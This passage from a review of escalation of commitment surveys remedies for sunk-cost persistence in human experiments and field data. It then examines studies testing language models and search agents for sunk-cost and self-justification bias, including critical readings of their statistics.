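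Pala and colleagues tested a different kind of information and got a somewhat more encouraging result. They asked business students to imagine sitting on the board of a supermarket chain and strongly supporting a discounting strategy. The students wrote a paragraph in favour of the strategy, decided how much of €1 million to invest in it, and then learned that it was performing badly. Before the second decision, one group received a list of factors the company should monitor. Another received a causal loop diagram, which shows how such factors influence one another, and a third received neither.

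| Group | Average first investment | Average second investment |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| Diagram | €760,000 | €433,000 |

In the second decision, the diagram group invested about €191,000 less than the group with no aid, a little over half a standard deviation. This difference was statistically significant, but the overall test across the three groups narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.061). The list worked almost as well as the diagram, so the arrows between the factors may have added little. Even the students without an aid invested less after the bad news than before it, so the experiment shows that people withdrew faster with help, not that help kept them from increasing their investment.

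These students had a strategy to defend only for the length of a classroom exercise, so it is unclear whether a list or a diagram would still help despite the distortions that Boulding and colleagues saw in executives. Pala and colleagues also point out a weakness in earlier studies, which found that information about alternatives, costs or the causes of failure reduced investment. The researchers gave people one such item at a time, whereas real managers receive favourable and unfavourable information together and can choose what to look at.

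### When a stopping rule encourages people to continue

A stopping rule can backfire when the results fall just short of it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted the case used by Boulding and colleagues and gave it to 128 MBA students. In the case, a company that makes emission valves for cars had launched a product two years earlier. The product's market share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two. Only some of the students read that the share had to be at least 25%.

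The product had failed by that rule, yet 72.6% of the students with the rule chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those without it. They also rated the results as less negative and the objective as easier to reach. Liang argues that the rule became a target. The results looked poor compared with the company's more ambitious original goal, but they were only 1.25 percentage points short of the 25% line, and people try harder as they get close to a goal.

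Liang also varied whether the student had launched the product or had taken it over from someone else.

| Who decides | Continue without a rule | Continue with a rule narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the product | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| A new decision-maker | 35.5% | 68.8% |

When there was no rule, handing the decision to a new person greatly reduced the share who continued. When there was a rule and it was narrowly missed, new decision-makers continued almost as often as the original ones, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Boulding and colleagues found that setting a rule and changing the decision-maker were the two best remedies, but in this case adding the rule removed most of the benefit of changing the decision-maker.

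In a second experiment, the product was in a much worse position, having fallen from an 11% share to 9.5%, below the 10% minimum. Again, more students continued with the rule than without it (60% compared with 43%), though the evidence for the overall difference was weaker. Among new decision-makers, the figures were 56% and 25%.

Stopping rules may still be useful despite these results, because nobody enforced the rule in either experiment. Students could read that the product had missed its minimum and continue anyway. If missing the minimum had automatically ended the project, how close the result came would have made no difference. Liang also did not test how close a result has to be before the effect appears, and students might well have responded differently to a product at 12% against a 25% minimum. The experiments do show that a rule that leaves the final decision to the manager also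 gives the manager a more comfortable standard to judge the result against. Such rules may be rare in any case. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using one to reduce escalation.

### Replacing the decision-maker

Replacing the person in charge should help if people persist in order to defend their own choices. The laboratory evidence, which includes results from Boulding and colleagues and from Liang, is mixed. In a 2022 study, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and their results led them to question how useful such a change is. FORRT lists the study as a mixed replication of Staw's investment task.

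Replacing the person who chose a failing project may not be enough to stop it. People who choose a project tend to like it, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2009 that this liking may account for the apparent effect of responsibility. If so, replacement would work only to the extent that the successor has a different view of the project. Olivola's experiments also showed that sunk costs can influence people who did not incur them, so a new manager may still be reluctant to waste the earlier investment.

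Dunegan and co-authors (1989) went into a working organisation to test advice that rested mainly on experiments with students. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but no support for reducing the risk attached to a project's failure. The second result seems to conflict with Simonson and Staw's success with making bad outcomes less threatening, although the two interventions are not identical.

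When a borrower gets into trouble, a bank's managers can recognise the likely loss and eventually write off the loan, or they can keep treating it as sound. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed banks over time and concluded that turnover among senior managers led banks to de-escalate their commitment to problem loans.

However, a change of manager and a write-off can occur together for other reasons. Mounting losses may lead a bank to replace a manager and also force it to recognise the bad loans. A new manager also has an incentive to report losses quickly, while it is still easy to blame a predecessor. That incentive could lead the new manager to write off loans that a more patient lender would have recovered, in which case a bias towards giving up too early would have replaced a bias towards persisting too long.

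Chulkov and Barron (2021) formalize one of these alternatives in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*. In their model, an executive chooses between two projects, as in Kanodia and colleagues' model of managers who escalate to protect their reputation. The executive learns privately whether the choice was right, then continues or terminates the project before the outcome becomes public.

An example shows the incentive to continue. Suppose half of executives are able and choose correctly 80% of the time, while the rest do so 50% of the time. Suppose also that executives who discover a mistake hide it by continuing in half of all cases. Able executives then continue 90% of their projects (the 80% that were right and half of the other 20%), and less able ones continue 75%. An employer who sees a project continue should estimate a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%, chance that its executive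 is able. Executives terminate the remaining 10% and 25%, so after a termination that chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or about 29%.

Continuing a bad project therefore protects the executive's reputation, but only until the outcome becomes public. An executive still at the firm then loses this advantage and may face a penalty for escalating, which an executive who has already left can avoid. In the model, the failing investment gives the executive a reason to leave, and the firm abandons it afterwards because the new leadership discovers what the old leadership had concealed.

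Chulkov and Barron compared this account with records of more than 3,000 US firms from 1992 to 2018. They looked at each firm's return on assets relative to its industry and at newly discontinued operations, which are parts of a business that a firm has closed, sold, or decided to close or sell. After a chief executive's unplanned departure, returns were lower and firms began to discontinue more operations. There was no significant link when the chief executive left because of illness or a planned succession.

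Planned successions are the most informative part of this evidence because they also put a new person in charge, yet discontinued operations do not increase after them. If a new person were enough to end failing projects, we would expect at least some increase. This suggests that much of the association comes from the circumstances that lead to unplanned departures. The evidence is not conclusive, because firms that plan their successions may have fewer failing projects to end, and a successor from inside the firm may have helped choose those projects. Departures due to illness are closer to a random change of leader, but a null result there could also reflect a small number of cases.

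Turnover can still cause a firm to abandon a project that was failing before the manager left. An executive who is hiding a loss is unlikely to reveal it voluntarily, so the firm may not stop the project until a successor takes over. The field data are consistent with this, but they do not show what would happen if a firm replaced managers at random. The experiments test that more directly, and their results depend on the newcomer's preferences and on what the newcomer sees.

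### Monitoring, and how lenders avoided it

In McNamara and colleagues' study of lending decisions, when a borrower's risk rating fell, the bank could monitor the loan more closely or reassign it to another manager. Both measures reduced escalation. Kirby and Davis had found a similar effect of monitoring in a 1998 laboratory experiment.

A downgrade triggered the extra scrutiny, but lenders helped decide whether to downgrade a borrower, so they could avoid the scrutiny by leaving the rating unchanged. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance.

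This limits what the bank could learn from its own records. Loans received extra monitoring only if someone had been willing to downgrade them, and those of the most committed lenders may never have been downgraded. Comparing monitored and unmonitored loans could therefore make the policy look better than it was across the whole bank. The bank could reduce the problem by starting monitoring after an event that lenders do not control, such as a missed payment, but by then it might have lost some of the time that an honest downgrade would have given it.

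### Denver's baggage system

Large projects rarely end with a single choice, though experiments usually treat stopping as one. In *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000), Montealegre and Keil studied the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport and divided the withdrawal from it into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the existing plan, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit.

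The system was meant to carry luggage across the whole airport in computer-controlled carts, and its failures repeatedly delayed the opening. The city recognised that there was a problem but kept to the plan, since it could treat each failure as a fault to repair. The second phase began when the mayor, Wellington Webb, brought in outside consultants to assess the system. Their assessment allowed the city to ask whether the airport could open without it. In August 1994 Webb ordered a conventional backup system, and the airport opened in February 1995 with the backup and a much reduced automated system.

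The backup let the city abandon the original plan and keep the airport. Until an alternative existed, the city could either continue repairs or have an airport that could not handle luggage, and continuing repairs may have been the better choice. This is why Cutting Your Losses counts redirection as de-escalation. It may also help explain why warnings alone so often fail, since people who accept a warning may still have no workable alternative.

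One case cannot show that projects must pass through these phases in order, or that Denver would have kept repairing the system without the consultants. The airport was also unusually visible, and every month of delay was expensive. A project whose costs are less public can go on longer before anyone re-examines it. California's child-support computer system began in 1992 under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, its estimated cost had reached $260 million and it was still unfinished.

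### Budgets that make people stop too early

People can also abandon projects worth finishing. Heath (1995) proposed that people set mental budgets for particular kinds of expense, track what they have spent, and stop when the budget runs out. They tend to set the budget at the point where total costs would equal total benefits. This keeps them from spending without limit, but it can also lead them to quit because of past spending when the remaining benefits exceed the remaining costs.

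Suppose a repair is worth $100 to its owner, who sets a budget of $100. After spending $80, the owner learns that finishing will cost another $40. The total would be $120, so staying within the budget means stopping. But the $80 is spent either way, and paying $40 for a repair worth $100 leaves the owner $60 better off than stopping. An owner who stops to stay within the budget lets a sunk cost affect the decision just as much as one who continues so that the $80 isn't wasted.

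On this account, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or cannot easily track what they are spending. Heath found that people were more willing to spend money than time to rescue an earlier investment of time, even when the two were of equal value. Money does not count against a budget of hours, so the new expense does not seem to bring the limit any closer.

Heath's work also points to a gap in the evidence for the other remedies. If researchers count every reduction in investment as an improvement, a technique that makes people abandon good projects will look as effective as one that makes them abandon bad ones. The students in Pala and colleagues' experiment, like those in Staw's, did not learn what further investment would earn. To judge a remedy fully, researchers would need to include some struggling projects that are worth continuing and count how often people abandon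 them.

| Intervention | Evidence | Effect | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bad outcome less threatening | Experiment by Simonson and Staw | Less investment after bad news | A related measure had no support in a workplace test |
| Minimum targets people set themselves | Simonson and Staw; Boulding and colleagues | Helped in the first, of little value in the second | People struggle to set an accurate threshold |
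| Stopping rule set by someone else | Boulding and colleagues; Liang | Less distortion and less commitment among executives | A narrow miss raised continuation from 50.8% to 72.6% |
| Judging the process | Simonson and Staw | Less investment after bad news | Two later experiments found no effect |
| Better information | Boulding and colleagues; Pala and colleagues | Little among executives; €191,000 less among students with a diagram | Managers distort what they read |
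| New decision-maker | Experiments, bank records and company records | Often less escalation, but cause is uncertain in the field | The newcomer may share the old preference |
| Closer monitoring | McNamara and colleagues | Less escalation overall | Lenders avoid the trigger |
| Fixed budget | Heath | Spending stops at the limit | People abandon projects worth finishing |

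## Investment stories put to language models

Staw's investment exercise is entirely written, so researchers can give it to a language model with few changes. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave it to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, along with three variations of their own, for 6,500 trials in all. They conclude that the model decides rationally on its own but escalates heavily when it confers with a peer or plays someone with a lot to lose. Their evidence that it decides rationally on its own is much better than their evidence that it escalates in the other conditions.

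### Staw's task with o4-mini

In half of the 2,000 trials of the basic exercise, o4-mini made both of the executive's decisions. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first decision. The table shows how much of the second decision's $20 million went, on average, to the division chosen first.

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
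|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Students in Staw's experiment put about $13 million back into a failing division they had chosen themselves, and much less into one they had inherited. When o4-mini had made the first choice, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million in 500 trials, and on average it gave $0.53 million less than when it had inherited the choice. This difference is statistically clear but small. Whether the division had done well or badly explains about 89% of the variation in the amounts.

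Responsibility may not have caused even that small difference. According to Barkett and colleagues, Staw reinforced his students' sense of responsibility by having them write their names on each page. For the model, they substituted a warning that senior management was watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement. The newly hired executive received no such warning. The model may have cut its investment because the prompt stressed sound judgement, much as Simonson and Staw's participants invested less when they expected others to judge their decision process. The new executive also inherited a randomly selected division, while in the other condition the model picked the division itself. If it usually picked the same one, the mix of divisions also differed between the two groups.

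Barkett and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as "rational divestment". That description is generous, since Staw's case materials do not show which division is the better investment. The model moved money towards whichever division had done better recently. This does not clearly set it apart from people, since participants in Białek and colleagues' 2021 replication also favoured the division that was doing better.

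### Advice, discussion and personal stakes

In a second study of 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. The vice-president proposed putting the new money into either the same division or the other one, and Barkett and colleagues recorded how often the model supported the proposal.

| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Reported support |
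|---|---|---|
| Good | Same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Same division | 0% |
| Bad | Other division | 12.6% |

The paper reports these figures as support for escalation, at 26% overall, or 520 answers. But if support means agreeing with the vice-president, 492 of those 520 answers backed moving money away from the original division, which is the opposite of escalation. On that reading, the model would also have advised taking money from a recovering division, although it gave such divisions about $14 million of the $20 million in the basic exercise.

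Support could instead mean recommending the original division. That reading fits the 85.8% but not the 5.6%, because the model would have turned against a recovering division only when the vice-president also wanted to back it. Only the 0% means much the same on either reading. When the vice-president wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model never endorsed it.

In another study, Barkett and colleagues let two instances of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages before dividing the money. All 500 trials followed bad results. They counted escalation in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when the prompt described the two as peers who would decide jointly, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when it described one as a vice-president with the final say and the other as an assistant.

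The money figures do not support these rates. The results table lists the average share that went to Consumer Products, one of the two divisions, as 0.992 for peers and 0.462 for the hierarchy, but these are the escalation rates written as decimals. If they were real shares of the money, the average over all 500 trials would be 0.728, whereas the paper gives 0.487. The overall figure is probably correct, because it fits the paper's reported average gap between the divisions, $12.70 million. The paper therefore does not show how much money went to the failing division under either arrangement.

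The 46.2% is also hard to reconcile with the basic exercise. Working alone, the model never gave more than 40% of the money to a failing division it had chosen. If escalation means giving that division more than half, adding an assistant with no authority raised the rate from zero to nearly one in two. That is possible, but the paper gives no threshold for escalation in this study, and the researchers may have counted it differently. In their discussion, they also group the peer study with those in which the model behaved rationally, but then call its results perhaps the most concerning. The study gives a reason to examine how pairs of agents reach agreement, but the 99.2% needs a replication that reports the amounts allocated.

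In the last study, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was declining while its rival gained momentum. The vice-president held stock options that depended on the failing division, faced a divorce and a child's college fees, and risked losing their job and reputation. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

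Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but nothing in the story makes 50% the neutral answer. The study has no version where the same executive has no personal stakes, so it cannot show that the stakes caused the result. Even if they did, the stock options give the character a financial reason to invest. Persisting can then be rational for the manager and bad for the firm, as in Kanodia and colleagues' model. Barkett and colleagues also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader who faces sunk costs and worries about reputation. A model that plays this role convincingly will favour the failing division whether or not it tends to do so outside the role.

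The result is less solid than the number of trials makes it look. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so about a quarter or more of the answers must have been exactly 64.61%, and another quarter or more exactly 83.60%. Repeating one prompt 2,000 times measures how consistently the model answers that prompt, but it provides little evidence about other executives in other companies.

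### A null result with little room for an effect

The *PsyAgentBench* experiments in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* varied how much the company had already spent, which none of the studies above did. They tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and measured how much more often it chose to continue when a business story included a sentence about prior investment.

The stories came in twelve conditions. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented the story as a routine task, and the project was either a textbook example or an invented one. The prompt also described the model as agreeable or as sceptical and independent, or gave it no personality. With 160 answers per condition, the effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve. The largest difference was 1.9 percentage points, or about three answers, and it was the opposite of a sunk-cost effect,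 since prior investment made the model less likely to continue. The paper puts the human effect at about 35 points, based on earlier research rather than on people who answered these stories.

The null result is consistent, but the stories make any other result unlikely. The model is told that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, so it does not have to estimate the chance of success or compare the costs. If it refuses to continue in every trial without a prior investment, a prior investment could make it somewhat more inclined to continue without changing any of its answers.

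The result is still informative. Most of Arkes and Blumer's respondents wanted to finish a plane that a rival had already outdone, so people can persist despite very discouraging information, and gpt-oss-120B did not. But an agent repairing software is rarely told that its present approach will take more work than the alternative, and has to infer this from a series of failed tests.

A more sensitive experiment would vary the project's prospects from hopeless to promising and find the point at which the model switches from stopping to continuing. If it normally continued once the chance of success reached 40%, but continued at 30% when the company had already spent a lot, the sunk cost would have lowered its threshold by 10 percentage points. An experiment that used only hopeless projects would not detect this shift.

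### A tendency that choices hide

A model's probabilities can show a sunk-cost effect that does not appear in its choices. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each, instead of writing text. They used one of Arkes and Blumer's original questions and an edited version, with and without prior spending, and reversed the order of "yes" and "no" in half the trials.

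The probability that Jev assigned to investing rose in every comparison, but all 2,000 answers still rejected the investment. Counting only the choices would therefore have shown no sunk-cost effect.

| Story | Order of answers | Without prior spending | With prior spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "No" first | 1.00% | 7.12% |
| Original | "Yes" first | 1.00% | 5.92% |
| Edited | "No" first | 0.00% | 9.16% |
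| Edited | "Yes" first | 0.00% | 9.39% |

Jev returns whichever option has the highest probability. With two options, the answer changes only when the probability of investing passes 50%, so a rise from 1% to 7% doesn't change it. Software that uses the probabilities directly can behave differently even when the most probable answer stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service program that handles a request automatically if the model's answer has a probability of at least 80% and otherwise passes the request to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person.

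The effect of prior spending on a closer decision depends on whether it multiplies the odds of investing (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) or adds a fixed amount to the probability. In the original story with "no" first, prior spending multiplied the odds by about 7.6. If it did the same for a project to which Jev would otherwise give a 30% probability of investing, that probability would rise to 76% and the answer would change to yes. If it instead added a fixed six percentage points, the probability would rise only to 36% and the answer would still be no. Imperatrice and colleagues tested only projects that Jev almost entirely rejected, so their data fit both possibilities.

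The rise may also not be due to past spending alone. The original question appears to be the one about the radar-proof plane, whose two versions differ in more than past spending, and those other differences may partly explain the higher probability of investing. The study's clearest lesson is that experimenters who report that a model never honours sunk costs should also report how close it came to doing so, at least when the model's probabilities are available.

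### Sunk costs in larger batteries of tests

Several research groups have tested models for many human biases at once. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the early studies, tested 20 models for 30 biases. Newer models have since replaced most of those 20. The researchers wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, fill it in for 200 management scenarios, which produced 1,000 tests per bias.

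Their escalation test does not mention sunk costs. It describes a past decision, gives evidence that a different one would have been better, and asks for the model's intention to change it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In one version the model made the decision, and in the other someone else did. The test therefore concerns responsibility, as Staw's did, not the amount already spent. (*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* makes a related comparison with records of search work.)

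The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that is 70% inclined to change its own decision and 80% inclined to change someone else's scores 10/80, or about 0.12. Because the score is relative, the same ten-point gap would give 0.5 if the answers were 10% and 20%. GPT-4o averaged about 0.12 on this test, so by this measure it was only slightly attached to its own decisions. Its score for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, was much higher at 0.60.

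Another test in the same battery deals more directly with past losses, although Malberg and colleagues classify it under mental accounting, the habit of keeping money in separate mental budgets. The model decides whether to make an investment after losing either a similar investment or the same amount on something unrelated. Neither loss can be recovered, so it should make no difference which budget the money came from. GPT-4o scored 0.74, a large discrepancy between the two cases. In the theatre-ticket problem on which the test is based, people who have lost a ticket are less willing to buy another than people who have lost the same amount in cash. If GPT-4o followed the human pattern, a sunk cost made it more reluctant to spend, as in Heath's account of people who stop because a budget has run out. A model can score low on escalation and still let past losses affect its choices.

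Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used Malberg and colleagues' tests as part of a broader benchmark. They state that in the earlier study, models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The test described above does not mention sunk costs, and the sunk-cost effect is not among that study's 30 biases, so their summary is not evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

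*CogBias* does not measure sunk costs separately either. It averages them with anchoring, neglect of background probabilities and preference for the status quo, as one family of judgement biases. Answers moved between the neutral and biasing prompts by an average of 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B. Any of these averages could include a strong sunk-cost effect or none.

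Huang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test ways of reducing bias. Instructions intended to do this lowered accuracy on the judgement tests by 4.4%. They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it writes an answer. At the best settings, this reduced biased answers in the judgement family by about 28%, averaged over the Llama and Qwen models. But it lowered Qwen's score on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points, and steering in random directions reduced bias almost as much. These results are not enough to conclude that the researchers had found where a model represents this kind of error, let alone sunk costs in particular.

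*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that Pagliaro's 2026 battery tested eight models for eleven biases, measuring sunk costs separately. It compared paired prompts with and without the biasing information and summarised each result in a Bias Strength Index. The sunk-cost effect was weak to negligible in all eight models. This is broader evidence than a null result from a single model, and makes it less likely that gpt-oss-120B is unusual.

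Pagliaro also separated chance variation between repeated answers to the same prompt from variation between different wordings of the same question. For most biases, wording was the larger source of uncertainty. Many effects were statistically significant when every answer counted as a separate observation, but not under a stricter test based on the different wordings. The same concern applies to the study of the embattled vice-president, because its 2,000 answers all came from one wording of one story.

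Other results are mixed. Imperatrice and colleagues report that He and Liu (2025) found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and that Chen and co-authors (2026) found effects whose strength and direction varied between models and conditions. On the whole, language models that read a short story about past spending show a much weaker sunk-cost effect in their choices than people do, and often no detectable effect.

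### Recognition and role-play

A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment it is given. Barkett and colleagues kept the dates (1967 and 1972) and the names of the two divisions from Staw's original case, so o4-mini had ample clues to a famous study. Human participants can also recognise an experiment, but few have read its results, the criticisms of it and the recommended answer.

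PsyAgentBench shows that naming a psychology experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. In its version of Asch's conformity experiment, participants judge the lengths of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as an ordinary task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials, sometimes stating the correct answer before overriding it. Researchers who had tested only the named version might have concluded that the model yields readily to social pressure.

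Recognising a sunk-cost question could have the opposite effect. Accounts of the sunk-cost effect usually describe it as a mistake, so a model that recognises the question may give the approved answer instead of the one most participants gave. The test with invented projects and no mention of psychology also found no effect, which makes recognition less plausible as the whole explanation. But the invented stories had the same structure as the familiar ones and still said that stopping was cheaper.

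Jev's answers to another classic problem show that performance on a familiar question is a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar one. The task is to say whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job *and* belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more likely than the job alone. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original problem and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version. Across 30 further versions it was wrong 54% of the time, and in two of them its accuracy went from 0% to 100% depending on the order of the answer options. On sunk costs, Jev chose correctly in both the original and the edited story, but its probabilities moved more in the edited one. This would be consistent with familiarity protecting against sunk-cost errors, though one pair of stories is too little to establish that.

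Role-play is the greater problem for the vice-president study. PsyAgentBench tested whether a model is more likely to grant a burdensome request from someone who has done it a favour. When a single sentence described the model as warm and cooperative, it always agreed, and when the sentence described it as sceptical and independent, it almost never did. The favour made no difference in either case. A prompt that supplies a career, a divorce and a portfolio of stock options could easily determine the answer in the same way. Checking this would require a comparison that keeps the character and removes the past investment.

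These stories also differ from the situation of an agent that has spent effort on a task, although the model receives both as text. In a story, one sentence reports the past investment, another may report the prospects, and the model chooses once between continuing and stopping. The prompt of an agent that has been failing for thirty steps contains pages of its own commands and their results, usually with no statement that the plan is hopeless. The agent's software also does not normally present it with a choice between continuing and stopping.

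## Agents started down a dead end

Researchers can test whether past effort affects an agent's next step by giving the agent a record of work it appears to have done already. Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services did this with search agents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. After a record of fruitless searches, eight of the nine models they compared were less likely to try a different line of inquiry, though the drop was fairly small for seven of those eight.

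### The Norwick Trials

Each run takes place in a fictional world of 19 to 29 very short documents. A program invents the names and events, so the agent should not be able to answer from memory. The agent has a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with short extracts, and a reader, which opens one document in full. It can make 12 calls to these tools before it has to answer.

In one world, the agent has to find out which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. They show that the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, that Dagny Hollman led the delegation and was the curator, that Hollman left the observatory in 1951 to establish an organisation in Harrowgate, and that this organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. A separate chain of documents leads from the event's organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian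 Analytics, but it never connects to the curator.

Xiao and Yu wrote records in which the agent had already taken 2, 5 or 10 steps along this second chain. The ten-step record begins with a search for the organising committee and another for Kalvane's biography, each followed by the search tool's real results. It ends with an instruction to continue from where the agent left off and then answer the question. The steps in the record do not count towards the 12 calls, so an agent with a long record has as many calls left for a new approach as one that has just started. A shrinking budget therefore cannot explain why an agent keeps following the second chain.

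A long record might affect an agent simply because it is long, so Xiao and Yu wrote a neutral record as a control. It has ten searches, the same number of results as the dead-end record, and almost the same length. Its searches return only irrelevant documents from the same world, so it contains as much fruitless work but no line of inquiry for the agent to continue.

The standard for a strategy switch is lenient. A run qualifies if just one of the agent's own searches returns a page where most documents belong to the productive chain.

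### Separating the dead end from the long history

The three conditions make it possible to divide the total drop in switching into two parts. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent switches, then

*p*(no record) − *p*(dead end) = [*p*(no record) − *p*(neutral)] + [*p*(neutral) − *p*(dead end)].

The first bracket is the effect of any long history, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end.

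Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched in all 200 worlds when it had no record, in 174 (87%) after a neutral record, and in 47 (23.5%) after a dead end. The long history accounts for 13 percentage points of the total 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5.

| Model | Switched after a neutral record | Switched after a dead end | Effect of the dead end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
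| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

All nine models switched every time when they had no record. The dead end had a statistically significant effect on every model except MiniMax M2.5, but the size of the effect varies widely. The median is 7.5 points, while Qwen3-Next alone raises the mean to about 14. GPT-5.6 Luna failed to switch in only seven of 197 worlds. More capable models were not clearly less affected, since Anthropic's Opus 5 failed to switch more often than its smaller Haiku 4.5. Xiao and Yu could not run this comparison with a tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, because its safety layer blocks fabricated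 records of tool use.

### Whose work it was

If agents persist in order to justify their own decisions, they should switch more readily when someone else did the fruitless work. Xiao and Yu tested this by turning the dead-end steps into notes, with one line for each search. Two versions listed the same searches, but one introduced them as the agent's own work so far and the other as a previous assistant's notes.

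None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often they switched after their own work versus someone else's. Fable 5 could take part because this comparison used notes instead of fabricated tool calls. For eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after someone else's work, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

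This null result may partly reflect how little room there was for an effect. The difference was exactly zero for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as it would be if they switched in nearly every run under both wordings. In that case the notes were not holding them back, so it could hardly matter whose notes they were. Qwen3-Next's results are more informative because its answers varied between the two versions, and they did not support the self-justification explanation.

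A single sentence about ownership can affect models in other settings. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session made it change its answer more often, by 7.1 points on average. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the first answer did not have this effect when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

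*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) suggests how these findings might fit with those on the search agents. Models adopted a moral judgement far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past view, although this effect was much weaker in newer models. But once a model had adopted the judgement, the source given in the prompt did not affect whether the model kept it after a counter-argument. GPT-4o kept it about 24% of the time whether the prompt had attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. Ownership may therefore influence which position a model adopts without making the model less likely to abandon it.

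The search experiment is thus evidence against self-justification, at least for agents that read about their past work in notes. It does not rule out every kind of sunk-cost effect. Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* showed that people also persist with things because of what others have invested in them, so an agent that disliked waste might treat a predecessor's searches just like its own. The experiment also does not count against explanations unrelated to sunk costs, such as copying words from the context, because both versions used the same words.

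### Other reasons for not switching

The switch rate does not distinguish persisting from giving up. An agent that spends all 12 calls on Kalvane and Meridian Analytics counts as not switching, and so does one that stops searching and answers "Meridian Analytics". The second agent's mistake is premature stopping, not over-persistence. A hasty agent could easily make it, since the question asks for an organisation and the dead-end chain leads to one.

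There is some evidence that Qwen3-Next, the model with by far the largest dead-end effect, tends to stop early. In an exploratory version of the experiment, Xiao and Yu rigged the agent's first five searches to favour the dead-end documents, instead of writing a record in advance, and then let the search tool work normally. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, but it changed direction in 24 of those. These 25 runs may be unusual, because they are the ones in which the model did not stop.

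Opus 5 allows a better test because it reached a normal search in 199 of 200 runs. It switched in 85% of those runs, almost exactly as often as after the fabricated ten-step record. This makes it less likely that its behaviour in the main experiment was a reaction to the artificial record. Most of the other models also switched in roughly 80% or more of the runs in which they reached a normal search, though Haiku 4.5 switched in only 49%. These figures have no neutral comparison in which the rigged searches returned irrelevant documents, so they do not show how much of the remaining failure to switch was due to the dead end.

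The instruction to continue from where the agent left off is another possible cause. A dead-end record, unlike a neutral one, gives the agent an obvious next step, such as looking up another name connected with Kalvane. An agent that was only following the instruction would therefore stay on the old path more often after a dead end, even if its past effort had no effect on its choice. Repeating the comparison with an instruction to answer the question by any route would show how much the original instruction contributes.

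The dead-end record also gives the agent words for its next query. A keyword search for "Kalvane" returns documents about Kalvane, which contain more names from the same chain. Xiao and Yu recognise this problem in a related experiment, where a user suggests a wrong answer and some models then search for it by name. Because the search tool matches words, they could not tell whether those models preferred the suggested answer or merely repeated the user's words.

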